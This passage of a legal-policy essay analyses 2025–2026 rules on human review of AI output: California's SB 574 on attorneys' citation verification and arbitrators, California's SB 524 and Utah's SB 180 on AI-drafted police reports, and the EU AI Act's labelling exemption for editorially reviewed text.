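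Farella's prediction is more plausible, because the next sentence of the statute regulates attorneys who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", which implies that they will keep using it. The State Bar's 2026 guidance offers a workable limit on delegation. Under that guidance, according to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), lawyers should not let AI agents make substantive legal determinations or file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. If the statute's ban on delegation is read this way, it adds little to the duty to supervise.

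The disclosure duty has a different weakness. The Assembly Appropriations Committee pointed out that the statute covers any system that *can* generate content, which probably includes AI features built into ordinary legal research platforms. If most lawyers use such a platform, most filings will carry a disclosure, and a judge will learn little from it. A disclosure also does not identify who checked the output. Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026) adds that the statute does not make clear whether a lawyer must disclose lesser uses, such as having AI edit a finished brief or summarise a deposition.

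### "The attorney" becomes "an attorney"

SB 574 also amends section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11. A court paper may no longer contain "any citations that an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified", whether or not anyone used AI. Umberg's original version followed the *Noland* decision almost word for word and referred to citations that "the attorney" responsible had not personally "read and verified". On 13 August 2026, less than three weeks before the final votes, the Assembly Appropriations Committee changed "the attorney" to "an attorney" and deleted "read and".

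Both changes affect what a court would have to establish, although Farella describes the provision as "amended slightly". "The attorney responsible" suggests one identifiable person, most naturally whoever signed. If that lawyer did not check a citation, the filing broke the rule. With "an attorney", a signer can answer that a colleague checked the citations. The judge must then determine who the colleague was and whether he or she was a licensed attorney and "responsible for submitting" the paper, a phrase the statute does not define. The law graduate who found the cases in *LNU* would not qualify.

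The new wording is ambiguous. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) and WilmerHale both take it to require verification by one responsible attorney. Read literally, however, it prohibits a paper from containing a citation that *any* responsible attorney has failed to verify, so every responsible attorney would have to check every citation. The drafting history favours the first reading. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) listed an agreed amendment under which the filing attorney would certify that they "or an attorney under their supervision" had read every cited case. The certificate was left out of the law, but the proposal shows that legislators were willing to let a supervised colleague do the reading.

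Such a certificate would at least have put a statement about the checking on record. The enacted rule still requires a signature, but not the verifier's name. Benesch advises firms to keep records of when and how they used AI and to designate an attorney to verify the citations in each filing. A firm that does this can identify the verifier at once. Otherwise, several lawyers may each tell the judge that they thought someone else had checked. The signer would still be exposed to sanctions, because under section 128.7 the signature separately certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law.

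### "Read and verified" becomes "verified"

Under the original wording, a lawyer who admitted that he had not read a cited case would have broken the rule even if the citation was accurate. Now he can argue that he verified it another way, such as by finding the case in a database and confirming that the quotation matched. Arnold & Porter notes that courts have not yet decided what "personally verified" means.

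The change makes little difference to invented cases, which nobody can verify, but it matters for inaccuracies about real cases, such as the misuse of *Singh v. Gonzales* in *LNU*. If "verified" means only that the case exists and the quotation is correct, the statute does not cover that kind of misuse.

A judge could still interpret "verified" to include reading. On 31 August, more than two weeks after the Assembly committee deleted "read", the Senate's floor analysis still described the bill as requiring attorneys to have "read and verified" citations. Senators who relied on the analysis may have thought they were voting for the stricter rule. But a lawyer accused of not reading a case would reply that legislators considered the word "read" and removed it, and that is probably the better argument about the statute. It would not help the lawyer in the federal courts of the Ninth Circuit,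 where the signer must read the cited authorities, and the California Court of Appeal's statement in *Noland* would still stand.

The deletion does give firms more freedom over how they check citations. The *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, wrote that the earlier text made citation verification "nondelegable". The word "personally" in the enacted version still appears to rule out leaving the whole job to a paralegal or software. An associate who shares responsibility for the filing could probably do the checking, and could use software to find the citations that need the closest attention.

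### Court sanctions, bar discipline and the firm

The citation rule has stronger enforcement because judges already impose sanctions under the section that contains it. The AI duties are in the State Bar Act and have no sanctions procedure of their own, so they depend mainly on professional discipline for enforcement.

| Duty | Main means of enforcement | Is the firm jointly responsible? | Does it cover discovery papers? |
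|---|---|---|---|
| Personally verify every citation in a court paper | Court sanctions | Yes, absent exceptional circumstances | No |
| Take reasonable steps to verify and correct AI output | State Bar discipline | No provision | Apparently yes |
| Disclose AI use to the court | State Bar discipline | No provision | Apparently yes |
| Do not delegate the practice of law to AI | State Bar discipline | No provision | Apparently yes |

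State Bar discipline is a real threat. In April 2026 the Bar brought charges against two attorneys over false AI-generated material in court filings, and a third agreed to a suspension. A federal judge might also enforce the AI duties through local rules like those in *Hill*, which incorporate California's professional standards.

A party who wants court sanctions under section 128.7 must first serve the motion on the other side and give its lawyer 21 days, or another period set by the court, to withdraw or correct the paper. A similar period applies when the judge raises the problem. A lawyer who verified nothing can therefore avoid a penalty under this section by correcting the brief once someone notices. This encourages prompt correction but gives a busy lawyer little reason to check before filing, especially if opponents rarely look.

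The section also excludes discovery requests, responses, objections and motions, so the legislature has kept the gap that forced Kang to look beyond Rule 11. If Cervantes filed the same letter in a California state court in 2027, the new citation rule would not apply to it. She would still have to take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output, and the court could still use the state's separate rules on discovery misconduct.

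Under older language in section 128.7, a law firm is jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees unless there are exceptional circumstances. This rule appears in the paragraph on motions brought by a party but not in the one on judge-initiated sanctions, although the section's general power to sanction covers law firms that are "responsible for the violation".

This means nobody has to prove that the firm supervised badly, and it gives the firm a financial reason to organise proper checks. But the liability falls on the firm, not on the managing partner personally. To hold someone like Webb accountable, a court or the State Bar would still need rule 5.1. The State Bar has proposed new comments on AI for that rule, but the California Supreme Court would have to adopt them.

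An apparent drafting slip in SB 574 may expose clients to fines for their lawyers' baseless legal arguments. Section 128.7 has long protected represented parties from fines for breaches of "paragraph (2)", which used to require that legal arguments have a basis in law. SB 574 made the citation rule paragraph (2) without updating the protection to match. ComplexDiscovery points out that, as written, the section now protects clients from fines for their lawyers' unverified citations but not for baseless legal arguments.

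### Arbitrators

SB 574 is stricter with arbitrators, the private decision-makers parties use instead of a court. They may not delegate "any part" of the decision-making process to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

The American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill, already offers an "AI Arbitrator" for certain construction disputes if both sides agree. According to WilmerHale, the software makes a preliminary decision and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and signs. Careful review of an AI draft would satisfy the law for a lawyer's brief but may not be enough for an award, because the software has arguably taken part in the decision before the human sees it. The statute does not settle whether thorough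 human review would make that permissible.

Enforcement is also uncertain. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* analysis, the January version made arbitrators responsible for all aspects of an award, regardless of any use of AI. The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed that clause the day it deleted "read". The final law does not specify what happens to an award if the arbitrator breaks the rule. It does provide for complaints against State Bar-certified arbitrators, but certification is voluntary. A losing party who suspects that software decided the case would also need evidence of how the arbitrator reached the result, and SB 574 does not require arbitrators to keep the AI's draft.

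## Police reports drafted by AI: keeping the first draft

California already requires police to keep AI drafts, a duty that SB 574 does not place on arbitrators. Since 1 January 2026, Senate Bill 524 has required any California police agency that drafts a report with AI to keep the software's first version for as long as it keeps the version the officer signed. A defence lawyer who obtains both can see which sentences the officer changed.

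### From body camera to signed report

The best-known tool of this kind is Draft One, launched in 2024 by Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft narrative five minutes later, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, explains that a variant of ChatGPT writes the draft from the spoken words alone, not the video. The draft will therefore omit a gesture or an injury unless somebody mentioned it aloud.

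The draft has bracketed gaps for details, and the officer must fill in or delete each one before submitting the report (Duffy and Williams, 2025, *How AI is being used in police stations to help draft reports*). The officer then signs to acknowledge that they have reviewed and edited the text, and can paste the report into the department's records system.

Some errors are easy to catch. In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and Draft One produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* that the officer editing the report noticed the error. Believable errors are more dangerous. In an example from EFF, a suspect says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show he is listening, and a draft might present this as a confession.

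These errors matter because other people rely on the report long before any trial. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies policing technology, told Duffy and Williams that a report can influence whether a prosecutor takes a case and whether a judge holds someone without bond. Officers may also reread their reports before testifying, and by then they may be unable to distinguish what they remember from what the software supplied.

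Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police executives in 2026 that "the software does not testify." In the Police1 article *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, he imagines a defence lawyer asking an officer what the AI added and why the report differs from the recording. An officer who signed the report but cannot explain how a statement got into it has a credibility problem, even if the statement is true.

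The problem is worst when an officer has used force, because courts judge force largely from that officer's perspective. In a 2025 opinion on immigration enforcement in Chicago, federal judge Sara Ellis described body-camera video of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asking it for a use-of-force narrative. She wrote that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate, according to The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns*. An appeals court later vacated her injunction because the dispute had become moot.

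### Drafts that disappeared

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals and marketing material. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window, the draft was gone. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

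Draft One's logs recorded little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. Like the clinic's log of the doctor's click, they could not show whether anyone had examined the content. Some departments could not count their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it adds a disclosure to each one and could search for the words "Draft One". Axon tracked which reports used the tool, and it exported the data for one Colorado department that was struggling with a journalist's request. It also told the department that a bug had let officers bypass, at least three times, the safeguards meant to stop them from submitting drafts unread.

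EFF concluded that Axon had deliberately made the tool impossible to audit meaningfully, and that an officer caught in a lie could now blame the software. Axon replied in a statement to Ars Technica (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that officers remain fully responsible for the content and that police have long saved only the final, approved report. Another Axon employee had pointed out that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft.

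The product manager's remark supports EFF's claim that the design was deliberate, although it does not show that anyone wanted to protect false reports. EFF also makes the stronger argument about word processors. If an officer deletes a sentence the software wrote, the old draft is evidence that he reviewed that sentence, whereas an old draft with a deleted sentence of his own shows only that he changed his mind.

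### What California police must keep

SB 524, as enacted and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. Under that policy, a report must name each AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer or staff member who prepared the report must also sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

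The agency must keep the first draft, which the statute defines as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It must also maintain an audit trail identifying the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. A draft does not count as an officer's statement, apparently to stop lawyers from attributing the software's words to the officer. Vendors may not sell or share the police data they process, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order.

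EFF supported the bill and warned that Draft One, as designed, could not comply with it. After the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that either Axon or its police customers would have to change their practice.

As introduced, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) went further than the enacted law: it would have required agencies to keep every draft in a readily accessible form and log who made changes. The enacted law's audit trail has to identify only who used the AI, so if one officer requests the draft and a colleague edits it, the trail need not mention the colleague. The law also gives defendants no new right to see the draft, so they must rely on the ordinary rules for obtaining evidence.

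Keeping only the first draft also makes it hard to tell an officer's edits from changes the AI made in a later draft. An officer who dislikes the first draft could request a second and sign it without reading it. The signed report would differ from the saved draft in dozens of places, and each difference would look like a human correction. A log of requests might show that a second draft existed, but the agency does not have to keep the text of that draft.

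### Utah's lighter rule

Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025, almost eight months before California's. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, requires whoever writes an AI-assisted report to certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy, but it lets the agency discard the first draft.

| | California SB 524 | Utah SB 180 |
|---|---|---|
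| Records covered | Official reports | Police reports and other law enforcement records |
| Notice to the reader | Fixed sentence, plus the name of each AI program | Disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content |
| What the author certifies | Reviewed the contents; the facts are true and correct | Read and reviewed the record for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Kept as long as the report | No provision |
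| Audit trail | Who used the AI and which footage | No provision |
| Penalty in the text | None | Agency policy must warn of possible discipline |

Utah's law is broader in one respect, because it covers any generative AI. The definition in California's SB 524 refers specifically to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An officer who typed a sentence into ChatGPT and attached some photographs, as the agent in Chicago did, could argue that SB 524 does not apply.

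Utah's certificate is hard to check without the first draft. A supervisor who doubts that an officer read a report has the signature, the final text and perhaps the recording, but cannot tell how many mistakes, if any, the officer corrected. The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish their AI policies. The Senate passed it without opposition, but the House struck its enacting clause on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), and it did not become law.

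In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that "at least two states" had laws on AI report writing, naming California and Utah. Texas and Colorado also have AI laws that affect the police, but *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) describes them as general statutes on matters such as prohibited uses and discrimination. Connecticut legislators discussed AI-generated police reports, but no proposal moved forward in 2026.

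### Comparing a draft with the signed report

Suppose Dunn, a police officer in California, answers a call about a fight in a shop between a customer, Cole, and the clerk. Both men talk at once. Dunn requests an AI draft of the report, edits it and signs the final version, and prosecutors charge Cole with battery. Cole's lawyer obtains the first draft, the signed report and the body-camera recording, and compares them.

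| Recording | First draft | Signed report |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk says, "I pushed him first" | "Cole stated that he pushed the clerk first." | Unchanged |
| A witness says the fight began by the freezers | "The fight began by the freezers." | Unchanged |
| Dunn says he is on Alder Street | "Elder Street" | "Alder Street" |
| Nobody mentions injuries | A bracketed gap | "Cole had a scraped elbow." |

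The audit trail names Dunn as the person who used the AI and identifies his camera's recording as the source. Dunn also signed the report.

These records prove that the software introduced the false confession, so Cole's lawyer can't plausibly accuse Dunn of inventing it. They also prove that Dunn vouched for the confession, so he can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The corrected street name suggests that he read at least part of the draft. His note about the elbow is weaker evidence of careful reading, because he had to fill in or delete the gap before he could submit the report.

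They do not prove that Dunn skipped the sentence about the push. He may have read it and misremembered who spoke, or replayed the recording and confused the two voices as the software had. An officer who checks a false sentence against his own memory may find that they agree, unlike a lawyer, who will find nothing when he looks up an invented case. The correct sentence about the freezers is also unchanged, and the two texts would be identical whether Dunn checked it carefully or never looked at it.

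Axon's user logs could narrow the possibilities because, according to EFF, they show when an officer opens a piece of evidence. If Dunn never opened the recording between requesting the draft and signing the report, he probably relied on memory alone. That might be acceptable for a simple traffic stop, but it would be hard to defend for a disputed confession in a noisy shop.

The lawyer also needed the recording to discover that the sentence was false, because the two texts alone would have shown only where it came from. SB 524 requires the audit trail to identify the footage but does not require the agency to keep the footage, so whether it still exists when the case reaches trial depends on other retention rules.

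Comparing the draft with the signed report reveals more when the officer has added something. If the draft contained no threat and the signed report said that Cole had raised his fist, a person must have added that sentence, at least if Dunn had requested only one draft. Officers are supposed to add what the microphone missed, so the addition would not be suspicious in itself. But Dunn could no longer blame the AI if the video contradicted him, and EFF's worry about officers who lie would largely disappear.

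### Time saved and time spent checking

Police departments buy these tools mainly to save time. Scott Brittingham, an officer in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Duffy and Williams a report that might once have taken him 45 minutes now takes ten. Officers in Heber City said AI tools cut their writing time by more than half. These are the officers' own estimates, and EFF notes that some agencies found no real saving and that results varied even within a department that praised the tool.

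None of these figures separates time spent typing from time spent checking, a distinction that matters for supervision. An officer who saves 35 minutes of typing and spends ten minutes checking may produce a better report than before. But an officer who checks a report on a half-hour recording in ten minutes can't have replayed it all at normal speed, and must be relying on memory for much of it.

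Atstupenas expects officers to check drafts less as they gain experience. He warned that they may compare the first few drafts with their notes and recordings, then stop reading closely after dozens have seemed accurate. The saved drafts could help a department notice this if, for example, an officer corrected something in most reports in January and nothing in June. But the drafts may have improved, so a supervisor would still have to check some of the June reports against the footage.

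The Los Angeles Police Department has a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a tool for drafting summaries from body-camera audio. When a police commissioner raised the risk of bias, the department's chief information officer cited as a safeguard the requirement that officers review their reports before submitting them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). Los Angeles will be an important test of that safeguard because SB 524 gives the department the records to find out how much officers change the drafts.

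### Refusals, bans and two orders in Arizona

SB 524 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. So far, the main pressure on police has come from prosecutors, who can decline to use a report, and from judges, who can give it less weight.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in September 2024 that they would not accept narratives produced with AI. Their memo described an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene, according to 610 KONA's *King County Prosecutor Won’t Accept A.I. Written Police Reports*. Connecticut's prosecutors, with the support of the state's police chiefs, imposed a moratorium on drafting criminal reports with AI. In the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *Chief State’s Attorney’s Community Engagement Board Gets Updates on Legislation* (2026), Chief State's Attorney Patrick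 Griffin said someone could go to prison because the system attributed another person's words to them.

San Diego's police department initially avoided the new record-keeping by not using AI to write reports. In December 2025, shortly before SB 524 took effect, it told officers that it had authorised no AI tools for report writing, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. By July 2026 it was asking vendors for information about such tools, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million, though it described the request as exploratory.

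The most direct consequences in court came in Arizona in November 2026, under the ordinary requirement of probable cause. A state trooper had arrested a driver for allegedly driving drunk at more than 100 mph. His report ended with a notice that he had used Truleo, a rival to Draft One, and that all the facts came from his own account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, a judicial officer in Maricopa County, noted that this original account was missing and that he could not tell how much of the report the AI had written. He said he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time" and released the driver, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

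*AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, by Pereira and Watts, reports that a state police representative replied that the trooper remains the author and must check the draft against body-camera footage and other evidence, and that a supervisor must review the report. That policy requires substantive review, but Fenzel had no record showing that the trooper had followed it. California's rule would have preserved the AI's first draft but not necessarily the trooper's original account, because the statute does not expressly require agencies to keep the notes or dictation that an officer gives the software.

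Later that month, Fenzel considered a Draft One report from police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb. He found no probable cause for a felony assault charge because the narrative did not show a threat of imminent injury, a reason unrelated to AI. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight, again because he did not know how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county making such findings.

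Fenzel found no false sentence in either report, and both officers had disclosed the AI use that caused the difficulty. An officer who concealed it would probably have avoided Fenzel's questions. California's audit trail makes concealment less tempting, because it should record AI use even when the report does not mention it.

Maricopa County's prosecutors have tried to solve the problem with better disclosure wording. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that two days before the Gilbert arrest, they sent police a sample disclosure in which the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation. That might be true if an officer asked a chatbot to tidy up finished notes, but it would be false for a typical Draft One report, in which the software selects the facts from the audio and writes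 the first account of them.

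## Published text in the EU: review as a way out of labelling

A California police report must disclose that AI helped write it, even if the officer checked every line. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text published for general readers on matters of public interest. Unlike the California rule, it exempts text that went through human review or editorial control, provided somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A reader who sees no label has little reason to ask whether the review took place, just as a patient has little reason to ask when a California clinic leaves out its disclaimer.

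Publishers have a commercial reason to want the exemption. VAUNET (2025), an association of private German broadcasters, warned that too much labelling could make audiences doubt the trustworthiness and value of editorial content. A publisher that is unsure whether its review qualifies can always add the label instead, so the exemption matters most to organisations that use AI and would rather not say so.

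### Which texts need a label

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the duty. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are meant to help national authorities apply it consistently.

Under the Guidelines, a text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated readers can access it, whether or not they pay. The labelling duty applies only if the text also aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts about something that matters to society at large, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. The duty covers much more than journalism. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle website's comparison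 of diets for people with a particular disease, a listed company's report to investors and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. Fantasy novels, internal company messages and most product descriptions fall outside the duty, as does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

The duty falls on the deployer, which is usually an organisation. If a newspaper's editors use AI, the newspaper is the deployer, and journalists who work under its instructions and control are not separate deployers. If a reporter approves a draft without reading it, her employer has broken Article 50(4), though she may lose her job. A platform that only carries other people's text is not a deployer. Publishers outside the EU are covered if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text.

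Human review exempts only text from labelling. A deepfake, meaning a realistic AI-made image, recording or video that falsely appears authentic, needs a label no matter how carefully an editor reviewed it. VAUNET wanted private broadcasters to have the same exemption as the press. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, also asked for labelling standards that recognise the "strict editorial standards and human editorial responsibility" that the media already work under (EBU, 2026).

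Article 50(4) contains a separate exemption for law enforcement. If the law authorises the police to use AI to prevent crime, they may publish an AI-written warning about a terrorist threat without a label, even if nobody reviewed it.

### What counts as review

The Act refers only to "a process of human review or editorial control" and defines neither term. Points 133 to 138 of the Guidelines explain what they mean.

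According to the European Commission, human review is the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement about the subject. It includes at least checking the facts, and academic peer review is one example. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body actually exercises control over the text and has authority to approve, change or reject it on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of its information and the reliability of its sources.

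These definitions come close to substantive review, but they require knowledge from the reviewer and authority from the editor, who may be different people. Under a literal reading, a specialist who found a serious error could count as a reviewer without having any power to stop publication. The Commission does not mention time for review.

Some activities never qualify as review: correcting spelling or grammar, merely having an editorial policy, running automated checks, or approving a text without engaging with its substance. The Commission gives examples of what qualifies and what does not.

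| AI-generated or altered text | What people did | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a newspaper article | The editor-in-chief exercised editorial control, and the publishing company holds responsibility | No |
| Academic blog | Colleagues peer-reviewed it, and the research centre holds responsibility | No |
| Public safety warning | A public official approved it on behalf of the civil protection agency | No |
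| Listed company's sustainability report | Professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, reviewed it | No |
| Website's articles on EU policy | Nobody deliberately reviewed them | Yes |
| Articles that a second AI system reviewed and edited | A human editor checked the grammar | Yes |
| Self-published book on climate change | No competent person reviewed it | Yes |

The example of the second AI system rules out the method that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* used without success. Most of the examples are easy to classify. The public official is the hardest, because the Commission says only that he approved the warning. An official might approve a flood warning within a minute whether or not he compared it with the forecast, but the approval would satisfy the Commission's definition only if he had made the comparison.

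Suppose a regional news site uses AI to turn the minutes of a council meeting into a 300-word article. The draft says the council voted 14 to 11 to postpone repairs to the swimming pool. An editor checks the draft against the minutes, finds it accurate and approves it, so the site may publish it without a label. If she had only moved a comma, the site would have had to label the article, even though the text would have been almost identical.

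The Commission's argument for requiring fact-checking is stronger than the argument against it. The Commission describes the labelling rules as a protection against deception and misinformation, and a reviewer who never asks whether an unlabelled text is true does not give readers that protection. A publisher could still object that Article 50(4) doesn't mention fact-checking and that the Commission has added a condition of its own. A court might agree, since the Guidelines do not bind it.

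How much an editor-in-chief must do personally is less clear. Few can read everything a newspaper publishes, and the Guidelines let the media keep their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. The natural reading is that an editor-in-chief can exercise control through section editors, provided one of them engages with each text. SB 574's reference to "an attorney" leaves a similar question open.

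### AI edits after approval

Under point 136, any substantive AI intervention after editorial sign-off voids the exemption, even if the review was sound. If an AI system modifies, adds to or rewords the text at that stage, the result counts as AI-generated or manipulated again.

Suppose the editor checks the facts in the article on the swimming pool and approves it. The site's software then rewrites the headline and first paragraph to attract more visitors from search engines, changing "postpone" to "cancel". The article now contains a false statement that the editor never saw. The site must label it or, presumably, have someone review the new version.

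The Guidelines do not define "substantive". Using software to correct a typing error should not count. Rewording is harder to classify, because the Commission includes it among the changes that matter without considering whether the meaning has changed. A news site that automatically shortens or translates its articles would be safest putting the human check after the last AI step. This fits the Commission's position that an AI-supported translation of a human-written article qualifies for the exemption if a person has reviewed the translation, and not merely the original.

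To enforce this rule, an authority has to know which version the editor approved. Otherwise it can't tell whether she missed the word "cancel" or the software added it later.

### Who holds editorial responsibility

The exemption also requires a natural or legal person to hold editorial responsibility, which the Commission defines as ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including its review. An individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold this responsibility.

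Readers should be able to find out who is accountable for an unlabelled article. The Commission wants the identity and contact details to be easy to find, and accepts a website's terms and conditions or, in print, the page with the publisher's details. It is stricter about the AI label itself, which is not clear enough if it appears only in terms of use that people often do not read. Readers may therefore have to search that kind of document to find out who is accountable, and they will not learn from the contact details whether AI wrote any of the article.

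The details can identify a company, or a function such as "head of compliance", instead of a named person. In the Commission's newspaper example, the editor-in-chief controls the text while the publishing company is responsible for it. This has advantages, since a company can pay a fine that would ruin an editor, and a job title stays accurate when its holder leaves. But an authority that starts with a company's name still has to find out who reviewed a particular article, if anyone did, whereas a signed brief or police report has a person's name on it.

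A publisher might appoint a figurehead who accepts legal responsibility for everything on a website but has no say in what appears there. This person would fit the words "ultimate legal responsibility" but not the definition of editorial responsibility in the European Media Freedom Act, the EU's main law on media independence. That Act defines it as "the exercise of effective control" over the selection and organisation of what is published, whether or not the person is liable under national law. The Commission says the AI Act's concept should be interpreted in line with media law, although it remains distinct and also covers organisations outside the media. An authority would therefore have a good argument that a figurehead does not count, and even if one did, someone would still have to review the texts.

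### How the record of each review disappeared

The Guidelines explain what review means, and the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content deals with how a publisher can demonstrate it. Independent experts wrote the Code with help from the Commission's AI Office, and signing it is voluntary. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026 after two drafts, and each version called for less evidence than the one before.

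The first draft, which an Italian banking-law website published as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), would have required a short record for each text. A publisher would have had to identify the person or body with editorial responsibility, describe its procedures and staff, note the date of review and approval, and keep a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address.

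The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 March 2026, removed the date and the reference to the approved version but kept the request for "minimal documentation" showing that texts had been reviewed. The law firm Cooley, comparing the drafts in *EU AI Act* (2026), noted both the deletion and a new duty to publish the responsible person's contact details.

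The final text of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, replaces "documentation" with "policies". It adds that describing the organisation's measures does not entail documenting "individual instances of human review".

| | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | June 2026 Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Procedures, and documents showing that texts were reviewed | Documents showing that texts were reviewed | Policies for reviewing texts |
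| Person or body with editorial responsibility | Identified | Identified, contact details published | Identified, contact details published |
| Measures and staff | Described | Described | Described |
| Date of review and approval | Recorded | Dropped | Dropped |
| Reference to the approved version | Recorded | Dropped | Dropped |
| Media companies with editorial standards | Same rules as everyone else | May use existing processes as evidence | May simply apply existing procedures |

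The December record would have been modest evidence because, like the clinic's log, it could have shown that somebody approved a text but not that anybody read it. It had to name whoever held editorial responsibility, but not the reviewer. It also needed only a date, not a time, so nobody could have used it to catch a four-second review.

The record would still have been useful. A publisher would have had to claim that each article was reviewed, and a false entry is harder to excuse than a forgotten general policy. An authority could have compared the number of texts an organisation approved in a day with the number of reviewers. Above all, the reference to the approved version would have made the rule on later AI edits enforceable. If the site had saved the article that the editor approved, comparing it with the published version would have shown that "postpone" was changed to "cancel" after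 approval.

### Press freedom and the case against records

The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected to the December draft in *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026). They called the proposed rules on procedures and documentation "a direct interference" with editorial freedom, which the law protects in both countries. They expected the rules to be difficult to apply and argued that the rules would undermine journalism's exemptions under data-protection law.

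Their objection is strongest where the regulator might abuse its power. A regulator entitled to inspect how a newspaper approved individual articles could target those that embarrass the government, and editors might become more cautious even if it never fined them. Newspapers also have other reasons to check their facts, including their reputation and the risk of being sued.

The protection of confidential sources is a weaker argument against the record as drafted, because an article's approval date and public web address reveal very little about who supplied the information. If an editor also noted which document or person had confirmed each claim, an inspector who obtained the notes might be able to identify a source, but the December draft made information on the nature of the review optional.

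The drafters published no specific reason for deleting the two items. Bontcheva and colleagues explained in general terms that they had made voluntary the parts of the first draft that went beyond the Act's obligations. That is a defensible legal argument, because Article 50(4) makes review a condition of the exemption but does not mention records. They also added a clause, kept in the final Code, stating that the procedures and documentation must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources.

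The press-freedom arguments don't justify excusing a listed company from recording who approved its sustainability report, or when. Under the final Code, media companies that already follow editorial standards and a regulatory or self-regulatory system can rely on their existing procedures, while all other signatories must adopt review policies. Yet the Code explicitly exempts those other signatories from documenting individual reviews. The drafters could have excused only newsrooms and kept the requirement for companies and public agencies to record the date and approved version.

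The remaining argument for the deletion is that the paperwork might burden a small organisation, such as a two-person website, and the Code is meant to be proportionate to an organisation's size. But most publishing software already stores the date and address of everything it publishes, so the extra work would mainly have been saving the approved text and recording that somebody had reviewed it.

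### What an authority can still prove

The authorities that enforce Article 50 are mostly national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. They can impose fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

An authority must first establish that AI generated or altered the text. The exemption lets the publisher withhold this from readers, but the AI system's provider still has a separate duty to mark outputs in a form that software can detect. Under the final Code, providers that sign will put an invisible watermark in text of more than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that such marks may be less reliable than those in very long texts, and they allow providers to restrict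 the detection tool to verified experts. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so many articles published in the autumn may carry no watermark. Even if a watermark is present, it would prove only where the words came from, not whether an editor had checked them.

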